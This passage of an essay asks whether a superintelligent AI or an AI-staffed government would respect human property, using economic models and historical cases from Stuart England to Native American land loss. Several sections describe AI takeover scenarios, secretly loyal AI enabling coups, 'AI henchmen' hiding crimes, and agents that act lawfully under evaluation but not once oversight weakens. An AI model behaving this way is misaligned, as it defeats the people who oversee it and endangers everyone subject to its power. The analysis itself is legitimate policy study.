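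One problem is that Thompson's game ends when the humans deliver, so the AI never gets a chance to take its payment back. An AI that did have that chance would have to pay with something people could use up quickly, such as food or medical treatment. A more basic limitation is that owners can't withhold property that already exists. An AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, but it could seize a data centre, whose owner could only threaten to destroy it.

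Thompson concludes that the worst outcome for humanity requires that humans can't punish the AI, that they can't flee, and that the AI is impatient. That may be right about people who still produce something the AI wants. But people who live only off their property face the worst outcome once they can't punish the AI or flee, even if it is patient. By the same argument, a patient AI has more reason to preserve workers' ability to produce than to respect their property. Thompson acknowledges that the argument also applies to slavery. A patient AI that owned people might give them food, medical care and education so that they would produce more.

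He also thinks an AI that needs nothing from humans would have little reason to steal, and that if its activities harmed people, they might be able to bribe it to cause less damage. But an AI can have no use for human workers and still want the land, electricity and chips that humans own, which is the most dangerous combination for an owner. It is also hard to see what people could offer as a bribe to an AI that either needed nothing they had or could take it.

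### An AI that can't control its own agents

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an AI might never choose between taxing and seizing human property, because it might decline to acquire the power to do either, for the same reason that people worry about building AIs. He starts from Piccione and Rubinstein's model of a jungle, in which the strong take whatever they like from the weak, and adds a paperclip-making AI that begins with no power. This AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialise, some in research and some in gaining power.

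Gans argues that switching on an AI creates a control problem for whoever does it if the new AI is stronger than they are, has different interests, and wants more than they and everyone weaker than them own. Humans have this problem with the paperclip AI, and the paperclip AI has it with any AI that specializes in gaining power, which would use everything it seized to gain more power and hand over nothing for paperclips. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off. It could safely switch on research AIs, since they couldn't take its resources, and they would avoid building power-seekers because they would face the same control problem. The paperclip AI would then get its metal by voluntary trade, and humans would lose nothing. Gans suggests that property rights might then enforce themselves, because AIs would gain more from their protection than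 from getting around them.

Gans doubts that the AI could build a specialist whose goal was to bring it resources and then stop. The specialist could never be completely sure that it had finished its job, and it couldn't switch itself back on after shutting down. It would therefore keep running and gathering power, using up resources that could have gone into paperclips.

Human rulers also have trouble controlling their agents. According to *The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin, 2018), this helps explain why absolute rulers, such as those of Imperial China, often collect surprisingly little tax. If an AI, unlike an emperor, can run copies of itself that share its goals, the conflict of interest that Gans's argument requires is absent. The argument also fails, as Gans acknowledges, if an AI can improve its own abilities without handing the work to a separate agent. Thompson assumes a superintelligence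 strong enough to control any sub-agents it creates.

Also, people haven't behaved like Gans's cautious AI. They have kept building more capable systems without knowing how to control them. Gans would presumably answer that a superintelligence would understand the danger better than people do. Even so, one AI that misjudged the danger, or thought it had solved the control problem, could end up with decisive force. Gans's argument therefore suggests that such an AI may be slow to appear, but it has little bearing on how the AI would then treat human owners.

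### An AI that wants to honour claims

Everything so far assumes an AI that wants to collect as much as it can. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's argument largely depends on a ruler who resembles a profit-maximiser, and points to Stalin and Mao, stationary rulers who presided over enormous destruction of what their subjects produced. An AI might also act against its material interest, in its case by protecting property it would gain from seizing, if its goals or training gave it a reason to.

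In Thompson's model, such an AI gets something extra each year from keeping human titles in force. When S is 100 and both T and s are 40, an AI without this extra benefit would seize property however patient it was. If its discount factor is 0.95, an extra 3 units a year is enough to make it tax instead. A weak preference for honouring claims could therefore save an owner from seizure, but the AI would still charge her the full tax. To honour her claim without taxing it, the AI would have to value doing so at 43 units a year, more than it could get by running the seized property itself.

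An AI might also refuse to take people's property, however much it could gain. One example is law-following AI, which is designed to refuse illegal actions even when its principal orders them, though this would protect owners only if the AI didn't also write the law. If the AI firmly follows a rule of this kind, the size of S no longer matters. The shareholder would need to know what the AI had learned to value, and how reliably it had learned it.

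Skaperdas remarks in passing that villagers who hire armed men, with no higher authority to enforce the contract, are more likely to get guards who rob them than the honourable fighters of *The Seven Samurai*. AI developers, though, do try to train the systems they build to have a chosen character. If one AI had no rivals, owners' safety could depend mostly on how well that training worked, since the AI's incentives alone give it no reason to spare people who live off their property.

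A kind AI would not necessarily help the shareholder. Thompson calls an AI misaligned if it gives no weight to human welfare, but an AI that weighed everyone's welfare equally might well give her dividends to people who had never owned a share. It could treat humans gently, as Hume thought people should treat creatures too weak to resist them, and still not recognise their property.

To protect a property owner, the AI would need to care about property claims in particular, and about the claims people held when it took power. It would still have to decide whether a share in a company that makes AIs remains valid once the company's product governs the world, and whether a heavy tax counts as respecting the owner's property.

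Even an AI with a limited goal might not leave human property alone. Gans repeats an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI might never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it could keep using resources to check.

An AI's original goals would also have to last. If an AI with decisive force turned out to have a weaker respect for property than its trainers had believed, nobody could correct it. Gans leaves open whether an AI that reprograms itself can make its later versions keep its original goals. If it can't, an AI that people had trained to respect property might no longer do so by the time it was strong enough to ignore those people.

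## Would a state with AI soldiers and officials obey its own property law?

A government strong enough to protect property from everyone else is also strong enough to take it, which political economists call the sovereign's problem. Owners would still face this problem under a government that ruled through AI, though such a government might seem easier to trust than a single AI without rivals. Its leaders would be human, would probably own shares and houses themselves, and might have taken office under a constitution that protects property.

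Some governments have left most property alone for centuries. They relied on human soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order, and on money from property owners. AI could free a government from both constraints.

### How English kings came to repay their debts

The Stuart kings, who ruled England from 1603, spent more than they took in and made up some of the difference by borrowing from people who didn't dare refuse. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London at 10 percent interest, promising to repay it in a year. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They received no interest for the next several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and repaid them in 1628. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, which caused many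 bankruptcies.

These kings could have borrowed more easily if they had repaid their debts, but *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains why that incentive wasn't enough to make them repay. A king at war who may lose his throne doesn't much care what interest rate he will pay in ten years. A king may also find another lender. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale. Parliament and the courts tried to hold the Stuarts to the law, but the king paid the judges and could dismiss them, and two chief justices lost their posts for ruling against him.

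After James II lost the throne in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament gave it to William and Mary on new terms. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer remove judges whose rulings it disliked. Parliament would agree to break a promise to lenders only if that suited the wealthy people it represented. It had also helped depose two kings within forty years, so the next king had to take the threat of being deposed seriously.

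North and Weingast's main evidence is that people became willing to lend to the government. In 1688 the government owed about £1 million, or 2 to 3 percent of a year's national output. By 1697, after nearly a decade of war with France, it owed almost £17 million, or about 40 percent. By 1720 the debt had reached £54 million. The government paid 14 percent interest on its first large long-term loan in 1693, between 6 and 8 percent at the end of that decade, and 3 percent by the 1730s.

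Later historians have doubted that the new constitution deserves the credit. If lenders had trusted it, they should have lowered their rates fairly soon. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and that they moved together with Dutch rates. Britain didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. The amount the government borrowed is harder to explain away, but it may have been able to afford larger debts partly because it was collecting more tax.

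Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the revolution's importance on narrower grounds. He thinks people had mainly doubted whether the Stuarts would respect Parliament's rights, and worried less about their own property. On his account, the crucial change was that Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods. It let William collect customs duties twice for six months, then for a year. Cox estimates that Parliament could threaten to cut off 7 percent of James II's income and 69 percent of William's, giving less weight to money the king wouldn't lose for years. Parliament was more willing to grant money that it could soon withdraw, so tax revenue, which had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

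Cox's method shows how AI could weaken this financial control over a future government. Suppose the government earns 90 units a year from AI-run businesses it owns, and collects 10 in taxes that the legislature has to renew every year. At Cox's discount rate of 10 percent, the threat to withhold next year's taxes is worth 10/1.1, or about 9 units. That is about 9 percent of the government's annual income, so the government would be nearly as free of its legislature as James II was. It would also have little reason to borrow from property owners, or to care whether they trusted it.

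North and Weingast also ask why Parliament didn't start plundering in the king's place. One of their answers is that it had no staff to do so. The opposition had dismantled the royal administration in 1641, and many people would have resisted building a new one. AI officials would quickly give any government a large administration.

### Why rulers can't sell the power to take

If secure property makes a country richer, a ruler and the owners should be able to strike a deal. Suppose owners produce 100 units a year when the ruler can take what he likes, and he takes 50. If they felt safe, they would produce 200. They could offer him 80 a year to give up the power to take more, leaving them with 120 instead of 50.

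The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever holds the legal rights to begin with. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2003) examines why this so often fails in politics. If the ruler in the example keeps his army, nothing stops him from accepting the 80 and then taking more. If he gives up the army first, the owners have no reason to keep paying him. No outside body can enforce the bargain, just as none could enforce the promises of Olson's autocrat. A country may therefore stay poor even though everyone in it, including the ruler, could be better off.

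The English settlement partly avoided this problem because each side kept something the other needed. William could not fight France without Parliament's taxes, and Parliament wanted him to fight France. A ruler whose AI systems produced his income and fought his wars would need nothing from the owners, so he could break the bargain without losing anything.

### Soldiers who change sides

North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had commanded a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. James II had one in 1688, and it was larger than the force William brought from Holland. But several senior officers, including John Churchill, went over to William, and James fled without fighting a major battle. So the settlement that made property safer depended on soldiers refusing to fight for their king.

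Parliament then made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without its consent. Cox points out that this forced any king who planned a coup to break the law while he was still gathering troops, which gave his opponents time to organise. Opponents might not get the same warning with an army of robots, because a government could build the robots lawfully to defend the country and then change whom they obeyed with a software update.

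Suppose seizing the shareholder's data centres takes twenty clerks, police officers and engineers, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing or of warning the owner. If they decide independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will refuse or warn the owner. If twenty copies of one AI did the work instead and all reacted alike, the chance would fall to 5 percent. Real copies would not behave identically, because each would see a different part of the job. But a copy that only had to correct one line in a database might never learn it was helping with a seizure.

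The similarity of the copies could also protect owners. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of refusing to help, the government would usually find no copy that would, whereas in a human civil service somebody generally gives in. The AI's developer would in effect make one decision in advance, replacing many separate decisions by officials.

Human refusal to carry out orders has never reliably protected property, and it sometimes works against people with valid claims. In October 2008 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, stopped his deputies from carrying out foreclosure evictions because they kept finding tenants who had paid their rent and didn't know their landlord was in default. Dart was declining to enforce the property rights of banks that had court orders, and they had to wait until he agreed to resume, though many people admired him for it. An AI deputy might have carried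 out the orders without noticing anything wrong.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help people seize power without others' cooperation. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone involved in building AI systems could give them a secret loyalty that would persist after other people started using them. Or a small group, perhaps within one company or government, could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

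The three dangers would affect property in different ways. With openly loyal systems, owners would at least know whom to fear. If the loyalties were secret, a government could pass good property laws and believe it was enforcing them while its police answered to someone else. If one group had sole access to the systems, judges, legislators and rival firms might be unable to find out what it was doing or to organise against it.

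This is still a forecast. No government today could run its army without people, and their ability to check it by refusing orders weakens only as far as machines replace them. But a government doesn't have to replace everyone. It can dismiss the people most likely to refuse once machines can do their work.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Developers could instead try to make the machines willing to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal, the person who gives it instructions, only within the law. Older proposals had programmers translate a few rules into code. The paper argues that this is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. An agent could look up the relevant law, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The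 law would place duties directly on the agent but wouldn't need to give it any rights.

O'Keefe is unsure which laws AI agents should have to obey, but he cares more about constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law (the rules on compensation for injury and damage) than about specialised areas. He is also open to letting agents occasionally do something that might turn out to be illegal. He thinks the case for requiring agents to obey the law is strongest where they do the work of government officials.

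This would protect the woman with a thousand shares from the crudest forms of seizure. If a minister told an agent to delete her from the register without a statute or court order authorizing it, the agent would have to refuse. It would also have to refuse to keep her company's servers after a court had ordered the government to return them. It is less certain that she would be protected against a breach of a minor rule about dividends.

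O'Keefe contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and obey the law only when it is useful, much as a drug smuggler drives carefully so that the police won't stop the car. A henchman would avoid crimes likely to get its principal into trouble and commit others whenever they helped. Unlike a human accomplice, it wouldn't testify in return for a shorter sentence. Its principal might be able to erase its memory, and it could hide its crimes from the principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about them.

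Henchmen would be most dangerous in government, because fines and lawsuits can discourage a company from using them, but legal immunity often protects officials and the state. A government staffed largely by henchmen would be "much more prone to abuse and tyranny", according to *Law-Following AI*. O'Keefe illustrates this with a story set in 2032, in which a president who is behind in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The order is plainly unlawful, but the president may think that a 2024 Supreme Court ruling protects her from prosecution. An AI adviser can pass the order on without involving any of the military's many human officers. A president with agents like these could also easily have someone's shares deleted.

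O'Keefe and his co-authors would therefore require anyone who wants to use AI agents in a high-stakes role to show first that the agents follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, also consider it essential to verify this before giving agents government power. Verification may be the hardest part. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that an agent might appear law-abiding during an evaluation and then break the law once oversight weakened. Property owners would have particular reason to worry, because they would not find out whether the agents really refused illegal orders until a government tried to seize their property.

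### When the ruler changes the law, or nobody is sure what it is

A ruler who can't make AI agents break the law can try to change the law. A new statute or tax could take an owner's wealth without any agent breaking the law. A constitution may forbid some of these changes, but someone has to decide which ones.

James II wanted to appoint Catholics as military officers, but a statute barred them. He dismissed judges who disagreed with him, and in 1686 the court ruled that the king could exempt individuals from the statute. A law-following agent that deferred to the courts would have accepted the appointments as lawful. An agent could instead be built to decide for itself whether a king has corrupted his courts. But if such agents made up the army, their opinion about the constitution would override everyone else's, and the country would have handed decisive force to its AI systems to keep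 it from the king.

Still, having to change the law first would slow a ruler down. He would need votes, or at least a public decree, before he could take anything, and owners could use the time to sue, protest or move what they could abroad. Parliament's ban on standing armies helped similarly, by making a king show his intentions early. The delay would protect owners least in a country where one person can make law by decree.

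Unclear law is a more common problem. When President Truman seized the steel mills, lawyers disagreed about whether he had the power, and the Supreme Court split six to three against him. An agent that refused to do anything possibly illegal would have turned him down. One that accepted some legal risk might have helped with the seizure, but would have had to hand the mills back after the ruling. Getting the property back may be good enough for the owner of a steel mill, if the agents obey the court. It is much less useful to the owner of an AI company, because the government could copy the company's model weights before returning them, and nobody could be certain afterward that every copy was gone.

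O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open how an agent should work out its duties when the law is uncertain. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss the proposal and its research agenda, but LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not try to report a consensus. A government would like its agents to accept the opinions of its own lawyers, who can usually find an argument for what their employer wants to do. Agents that followed those opinions would give property owners little protection against the government. If agents relied on their own reading of the law, every copy might make the same mistake, whereas a human official who misreads a statute usually has a colleague who reads it differently. Deferring to the courts seems the most promising choice, as long as judges can act quickly and the government can't choose new ones.

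### Governments that would rather have henchmen

Law-following AI would restrain the same politicians who would have to require it. O'Keefe observes that every legal constraint on an AI makes it harder for its principal to get what it wants, so some principals will prefer "henchmen", AI systems willing to break the law for them, if they can get them. This incentive would apply to presidents as well as criminals.

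A government might accept the restraint anyway if it expected to lose the next election. Any henchmen it left behind would work for its opponents, who might use them against its supporters' property. This resembles Assadi's argument about AIs that expect to become obsolete, and it has a similar weakness, because a government that can use henchmen to stay in power has no successor to fear. The time to adopt such a rule is therefore before AI does much of a government's work, while each party still expects to be out of office at some point.

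Competition between states might weaken the rule. A government could argue that scrupulous soldiers put it at a disadvantage against an enemy that has none. But respecting property at home barely weakens an army against a foreign enemy, so a state could require its agents to obey domestic law strictly while giving commanders more freedom abroad.

The proposal has no direct effect on states that never adopt law-following AI. If the shareholder's company owned data centres in four countries and only one of them required its agents to obey the law, her claim would be only partly protected, even if her own government behaved perfectly. Companies might prefer to build where the law restrained the state's agents, which would give governments some reason to adopt the rule, much as North and Weingast's kings had a reason to repay their lenders. But the incentive would fade in the same way once a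 government could build all the data centres it wanted with its own machines.

A government could also abandon the rule later. Parliament could count on noticing if William tried to raise an army without its consent, but replacing one AI model with another might leave no visible sign. If the law-following agents refused to help with the replacement, the government could have a few engineers do it. The check would then depend again on people, in this case on whether those engineers were willing to refuse.

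### The US government and Anthropic's models

Governments can already stop AI companies from using what they own. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic was able to restore them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order issued that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

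This was regulation, not confiscation. Anthropic kept its models, computers and other products, and the government didn't run the models for its own profit or give them to anyone else. American courts sometimes treat a regulation that goes too far as a taking of property. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 19 days.

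Even so, the order shows how little force a state needs when a company expects the state to win. The government didn't have to send anyone to a data centre. It also based the order on an existing legal power, so law-following agents in the Commerce Department might not have refused to carry it out. Broad powers of this kind let a government make an asset worthless for a time without taking it, and a government could threaten to use them to get something else from the owner. The models came back within three weeks, which suggests that something limited what the government wanted or could do. It might have been the law, lobbying, the cost to American business or a change of mind, and an owner would need to know which before relying on it again.

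### A constitution that AI enforces for ever

Acemoglu's bargains fail because nobody has the power to enforce them against the ruler. AI might eventually be able to enforce them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the mental work people do, would make it possible to keep an institution faithful to a fixed set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

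Human institutions change partly because the people in them die, and their successors have different values and read the same documents differently. Since 1791, the US Constitution has barred the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In 2005, when the men who drafted that clause could no longer be asked what they had meant, the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that "public use" could include taking people's homes for a private development.

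An institution made up of AI systems could avoid this kind of drift. It could store many copies of its constitution, and of the AI systems that first interpreted it, in different places so that it could detect and repair any damage. If a dispute arose over a clause ten thousand years later, it could run one of the original systems and ask how the clause applied. It could also compare the systems in daily use with the originals and replace any that had changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last as long as they describe if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to establish it and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible, not that anyone should do it.

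A property clause in such a constitution could solve the problem in Acemoglu's example. The ruler could give up his army to the AI institution, which would make the owners pay him 80 units a year and stop anyone from taking more. Both sides would have to trust the institution instead of each other. It would hold decisive force, and nobody could correct it if its builders had made a mistake. The ruler would also have to agree while he could still refuse, and he might well prefer an AI that enforced a constitution making him the owner of everything.

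The clause would protect whatever its drafters regarded as property. In 1857 the US Supreme Court ruled in the Dred Scott case that Congress couldn't ban slavery in the western territories, partly because this would deprive slave owners of their property. Eight years later the Thirteenth Amendment freed some four million people without compensating their owners. If an incorruptible enforcer had locked in the Constitution as the Court read it in 1857 and prevented any amendment, those people and their descendants would have remained property. Future owners might likewise have claims that later generations find monstrous, perhaps to AI systems that turn out to be capable of suffering.

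An amendment procedure would reduce the risk of making a mistake permanent, but it would also weaken the guarantee. If two-thirds of voters could amend the property clause, the AI would carry out whatever they decided, even if they voted to take away some group's property titles. Owners would then be safe from a president with a private army but not from a large enough majority. The drafters could make the clause harder to amend than the rest of the constitution, but the harder it was to amend, the harder it would be to correct a mistake.

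The clause also might not cover everyone. An AI could enforce a constitution that protected property only for one family, one nation or one company's founders as reliably as a fair one. In the past, people excluded by such laws could hope that new judges would read the law differently, or that soldiers would one day refuse to defend it. Under the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, there might be no new judges, and the soldiers would be the same ones as at the beginning.

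## What happened to property when a much stronger power took over?

Property owners have often come under a government or an army they couldn't resist. Some lost everything within a few years, while others kept their estates for generations. It helps to compare the cases by how unequal the two sides were, whether they already lived under the same law, whether the stronger side still wanted something the owners produced, and how much property it took.

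The loss of Native American land is a useful first case because the balance of power shifted enormously over the nearly three centuries it took.

### Paying for land that settlers might have seized

The English colonies and later the United States paid for much of the land they acquired. The payments came to some $800 million by the twentieth century, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. That is about 42 cents an acre across the contiguous states. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) model when settlers and tribes would negotiate over land and when they would fight. Each side compares a treaty with what it could expect from a war, and the price depends on that comparison.

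Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 units to the settlers and 60 to the tribe that lives there. The settlers have a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 15 units by fighting. The settlers can expect 55 units from a war (70 less 15), so they will pay up to 45 for the land to avoid one. The tribe can expect only 3 (30 percent of 60, less 15), so any payment above that leaves it better off than a war would. Both sides will therefore sign a treaty if the settlers offer 20.

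Wars with the tribes were dangerous and expensive. In King Philip's War in the 1670s, one in twelve of Plymouth Colony's adult men died and more than half its towns were damaged, according to Kades's *The Dark Side of Efficiency*. New England's colonists fought only one other Indian war in their first century. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress that an Indian war could win nothing but land, which the country could buy for less. The new country's army then lost two of the three battles it fought to clear what is now the Midwest.

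But the tribe in the example accepts 20 units because the settlers can attack. If it could refuse to sell without risking war, it would hold out for at least 60. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, therefore object to treating trade and war as opposites. In their model, the settlers choose how much violence to use before they make an offer, and they use it to lower the price. Outside support makes it easier for the tribe to resist, which reduces the violence and raises the price.

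Kades also argues that raid or trade is a false choice, because American negotiators mixed purchases with bluffs, bribes and threats. When the Creeks' leaders refused to sell their land in Georgia in the 1820s, officials bribed another faction to sign it over. In his hypothetical example, peace is worth 10 units to the two sides together, and war would destroy 8 of them. The United States gets 9 of the 10 if it alone bargains hard, but only 3 if the tribe alone does, so it had good reason to threaten war even when it didn't want one.

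Disease and settlement lowered the price further. Smallpox and other European diseases killed far more people than soldiers did, and settlers' farms drove away the game that tribes hunted. If the land in the example were worth only 20 to the tribe, the tribe would expect to lose 9 by fighting and would take almost any payment. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested the role of force in treaties with the tribes and concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce what it paid. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres for $1.41 million, about 6 cents an acre, and the government didn't keep its side of the bargain.

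A signed sale is weak evidence that the buyer respected the seller's property. An AI with decisive force could buy out every human shareholder by contract, at a price set by what the shareholders could get if they refused.

### Who made the rules of sale

British and American law barred tribes from seeking a second buyer to raise the price of their land. After 1763 only the Crown could legally buy tribal land, although Little (2023) notes in *Order, Economy, and Legality* that colonists partly ignored the rule and that Washington made illegal purchases. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could acquire land from Indians. Kades considers this rule essential to taking the continent cheaply, because it prevented white buyers from bidding against one another.

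The legal historian Stuart Banner argues in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) that most transfers of Indian land fell between a free sale and a conquest. English colonists in the seventeenth century generally treated Indians as owners of their land. By the early nineteenth century, American lawyers had come to think of them as occupants, with a right to stay until the government acquired that right. The tribes hadn't agreed to this change. Banner argues that it happened because whites had gained the power to decide which rules governed a sale, and that this power often mattered more than the threat of violence in a particular negotiation.

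In 1835 the Supreme Court called the Indians' right of occupancy "as sacred as the fee simple", or full ownership, of the whites. Singer's *Indian Title* recounts that in 1955 the Court described such a claim as "not a property right". The federal government had sold timber from land in Alaska that a group of Tlingit people claimed, and the Court held that the Constitution didn't require the government to pay them. The law in this case protected the Alaskans it recognised as owners but not the Tlingit, although Assadi uses Alaska to illustrate how safe a weak minority's property can be.

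*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and McConnell, 2021) compared the land that tribes once occupied with the land they hold today. Tribes in the contiguous United States have lost 98.8 percent of their historical land, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Beyond ‘Trail of Tears’*. The tribes that still exist have, on average, 2.6 percent as much land as before.

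### What a standing army changed

In the fifty years after 1790, the United States signed more treaties with Native American tribes than it fought battles against them, by Anderson and McChesney's count. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and the number of battles rose sharply after the Army expanded in the Civil War, according to Reason's summary of the data, *The War-Treaty Ratio*. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with tribes but agreed to honour the roughly 368 it had already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*.

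Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this change to the growth of a permanent professional army. Before then, settlers who wanted a war generally had to fight it themselves or rely on a local militia. A standing army moved the cost to taxpayers elsewhere and employed officers whose careers benefited from war.

In the example, suppose the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90 percent, and negotiating a treaty costs 12 units, perhaps because no single chief can speak for all the bands. If the settlers fight for themselves, they can expect 75 from a war, so they will spend up to 25 on a treaty. That leaves as much as 13 for the tribe, which accepts because it would lose by fighting. If an army fights at someone else's expense, the settlers can expect 90 from a war and will spend no more than 10 on a treaty, which is less than the negotiations cost. So they call for the army, although war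 costs the country as a whole more than a treaty would.

The mechanism is plausible, but the count of battles is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s and the Independent Institute dates it to the end of the Civil War, so it isn't clear which increase in fighting the army should explain. Wars also helped create the army. Windisch (2018) argues that Americans came to accept a standing army only after a disastrous defeat by the tribes of the Ohio country in 1791. Friedman (2014) warns that many small clashes probably went unrecorded. Militias presumably kept fewer records of their fighting than the Army did, so the count may exaggerate how much violence grew.

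Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022), in *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, studied six western military departments from 1869 to 1890. On average, a department had a deadly clash in 21 percent of months. A large rise in immigration, together with good railroad access, raised the monthly probability of a clash by about 10 percentage points, while the number of troops made very little difference. A professional army existed throughout those years, so the study can't show what happened when the army replaced the militias. The results suggest that once the army was there, fighting depended mostly on how many people wanted the land.

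### The Cherokees

By the late 1820s the Cherokees had a written constitution, courts, a newspaper in their own language and treaties with the United States that guaranteed their land. Many ran farms, mills or ferries, and the richest owned plantations and slaves. Being productive and having a recognised legal claim were not enough to protect their property.

Georgia extended its laws over the Cherokee, barred them from testifying against whites, and gave their land to white citizens in a lottery. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson didn't enforce it. Joseph Vann, one of the wealthiest Cherokees, lost his brick mansion and plantation because he had hired a white overseer, which a Georgia law prohibited. In 1835 a small faction signed away the remaining Cherokee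 land in the East for $5 million, against the wishes of the Cherokee government. The Army removed most of the population in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 people died.

Assadi doubts that the seizure was rational. He contrasts it with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of encouraging Indians to take up modern farming, which would let them live on less land and part with the rest. He thinks this policy was working until Jackson abandoned it, both because of racism and because the government couldn't keep settlers out.

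The historical record makes the two presidents look more alike. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would acquire the Indian land there as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. The following year Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Indians fall into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay. Assadi himself said on AXRP that Jefferson had a partly coerced sale in mind, and that Indians who farmed might need around 10 percent of their land. Even in Assadi's example of rational restraint, then, they would have lost about 90 percent of it.

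Assadi also says that breaking the treaties made other tribes less willing to negotiate and the later wars more costly. The United States spent more than $30 million and lost some 1,500 soldiers in the war to remove the Seminoles from Florida, which began in 1835. But tribes were still signing treaties with the government in the 1860s, though many had little choice. And the Georgians who won Cherokee farms in the lottery didn't bear the cost of the Florida war. A seizure can benefit the people who demand it even when it hurts their country as a whole, which weakens any argument that rational powers will leave property alone.

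### Princes the British needed

Assadi's better examples are conquerors who ruled through the people they had defeated. The British left hundreds of princes in place in India, and princely states still covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent at independence in 1947. The princes collected taxes, kept order and supplied troops, and the British could not easily have found enough officials to replace them.

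Under British dominance, India's princes could lose their revenues or their states. In 1853 the British pressed the Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled one of the largest princely states, into handing over the revenues of Berar, a rich cotton province, to pay for troops they had made him maintain. Between 1848 and 1856 they annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and then Awadh because, they said, its king governed badly. The great rebellion of 1857 followed. In March 1858 the governor-general confiscated nearly all the land in Awadh, then returned most of it to landlords who submitted. Later that year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and the annexations largely stopped because the British had learned that they needed the princes as allies.

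When the Indian army took over Hyderabad in 1948, the Nizam kept a vast private fortune and received an annual payment from the government, although Assadi said on AXRP that the royal family lost its property only that year. India abolished such payments in 1971. By then it had run the former princely states for more than twenty years and no longer needed their rulers' cooperation.

Assadi also points out that Aztec royalty joined the Spanish nobility. Hernán Cortés gave Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the town of Tacuba and the right to its people's tribute and labour. As with the Indian princes, this helped the conquerors govern, but it did little for the people of Tacuba.

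### How English lords lost their land

By 1086, twenty years after the Norman Conquest, thousands of English lords had lost their estates, and those lords still holding land had only about 5 percent of it by value. This happened even though they had more in common with their conqueror than landowners in Mexico or India did. William of Normandy shared their religion and much of their way of life, claimed to be the lawful heir of Edward the Confessor, and promised to uphold Edward's laws. At first he let many lords who submitted keep their estates or buy them back, but after several rebellions he gave most of the land to his followers.

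William replaced English landlords with Normans without abolishing property. His survey, Domesday Book, recorded who had held each estate on the day King Edward died and who held it in 1086, and it generally treated the new holder as the old one's legal successor. The boundaries, rents and duties survived, and most peasants went on ploughing the same fields. Monasteries kept most of their land too. William needed the peasants' work and landlords who would supply soldiers, but those landlords didn't have to be English.

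A new power can keep the register, the companies and the courts while replacing the owners' names. For a shareholder, this may be more worrying than the collapse of a legal system. It is also compatible with Assadi's claim that every complex economy needs secure property, because the Normans' property became quite secure.

### Tasmania

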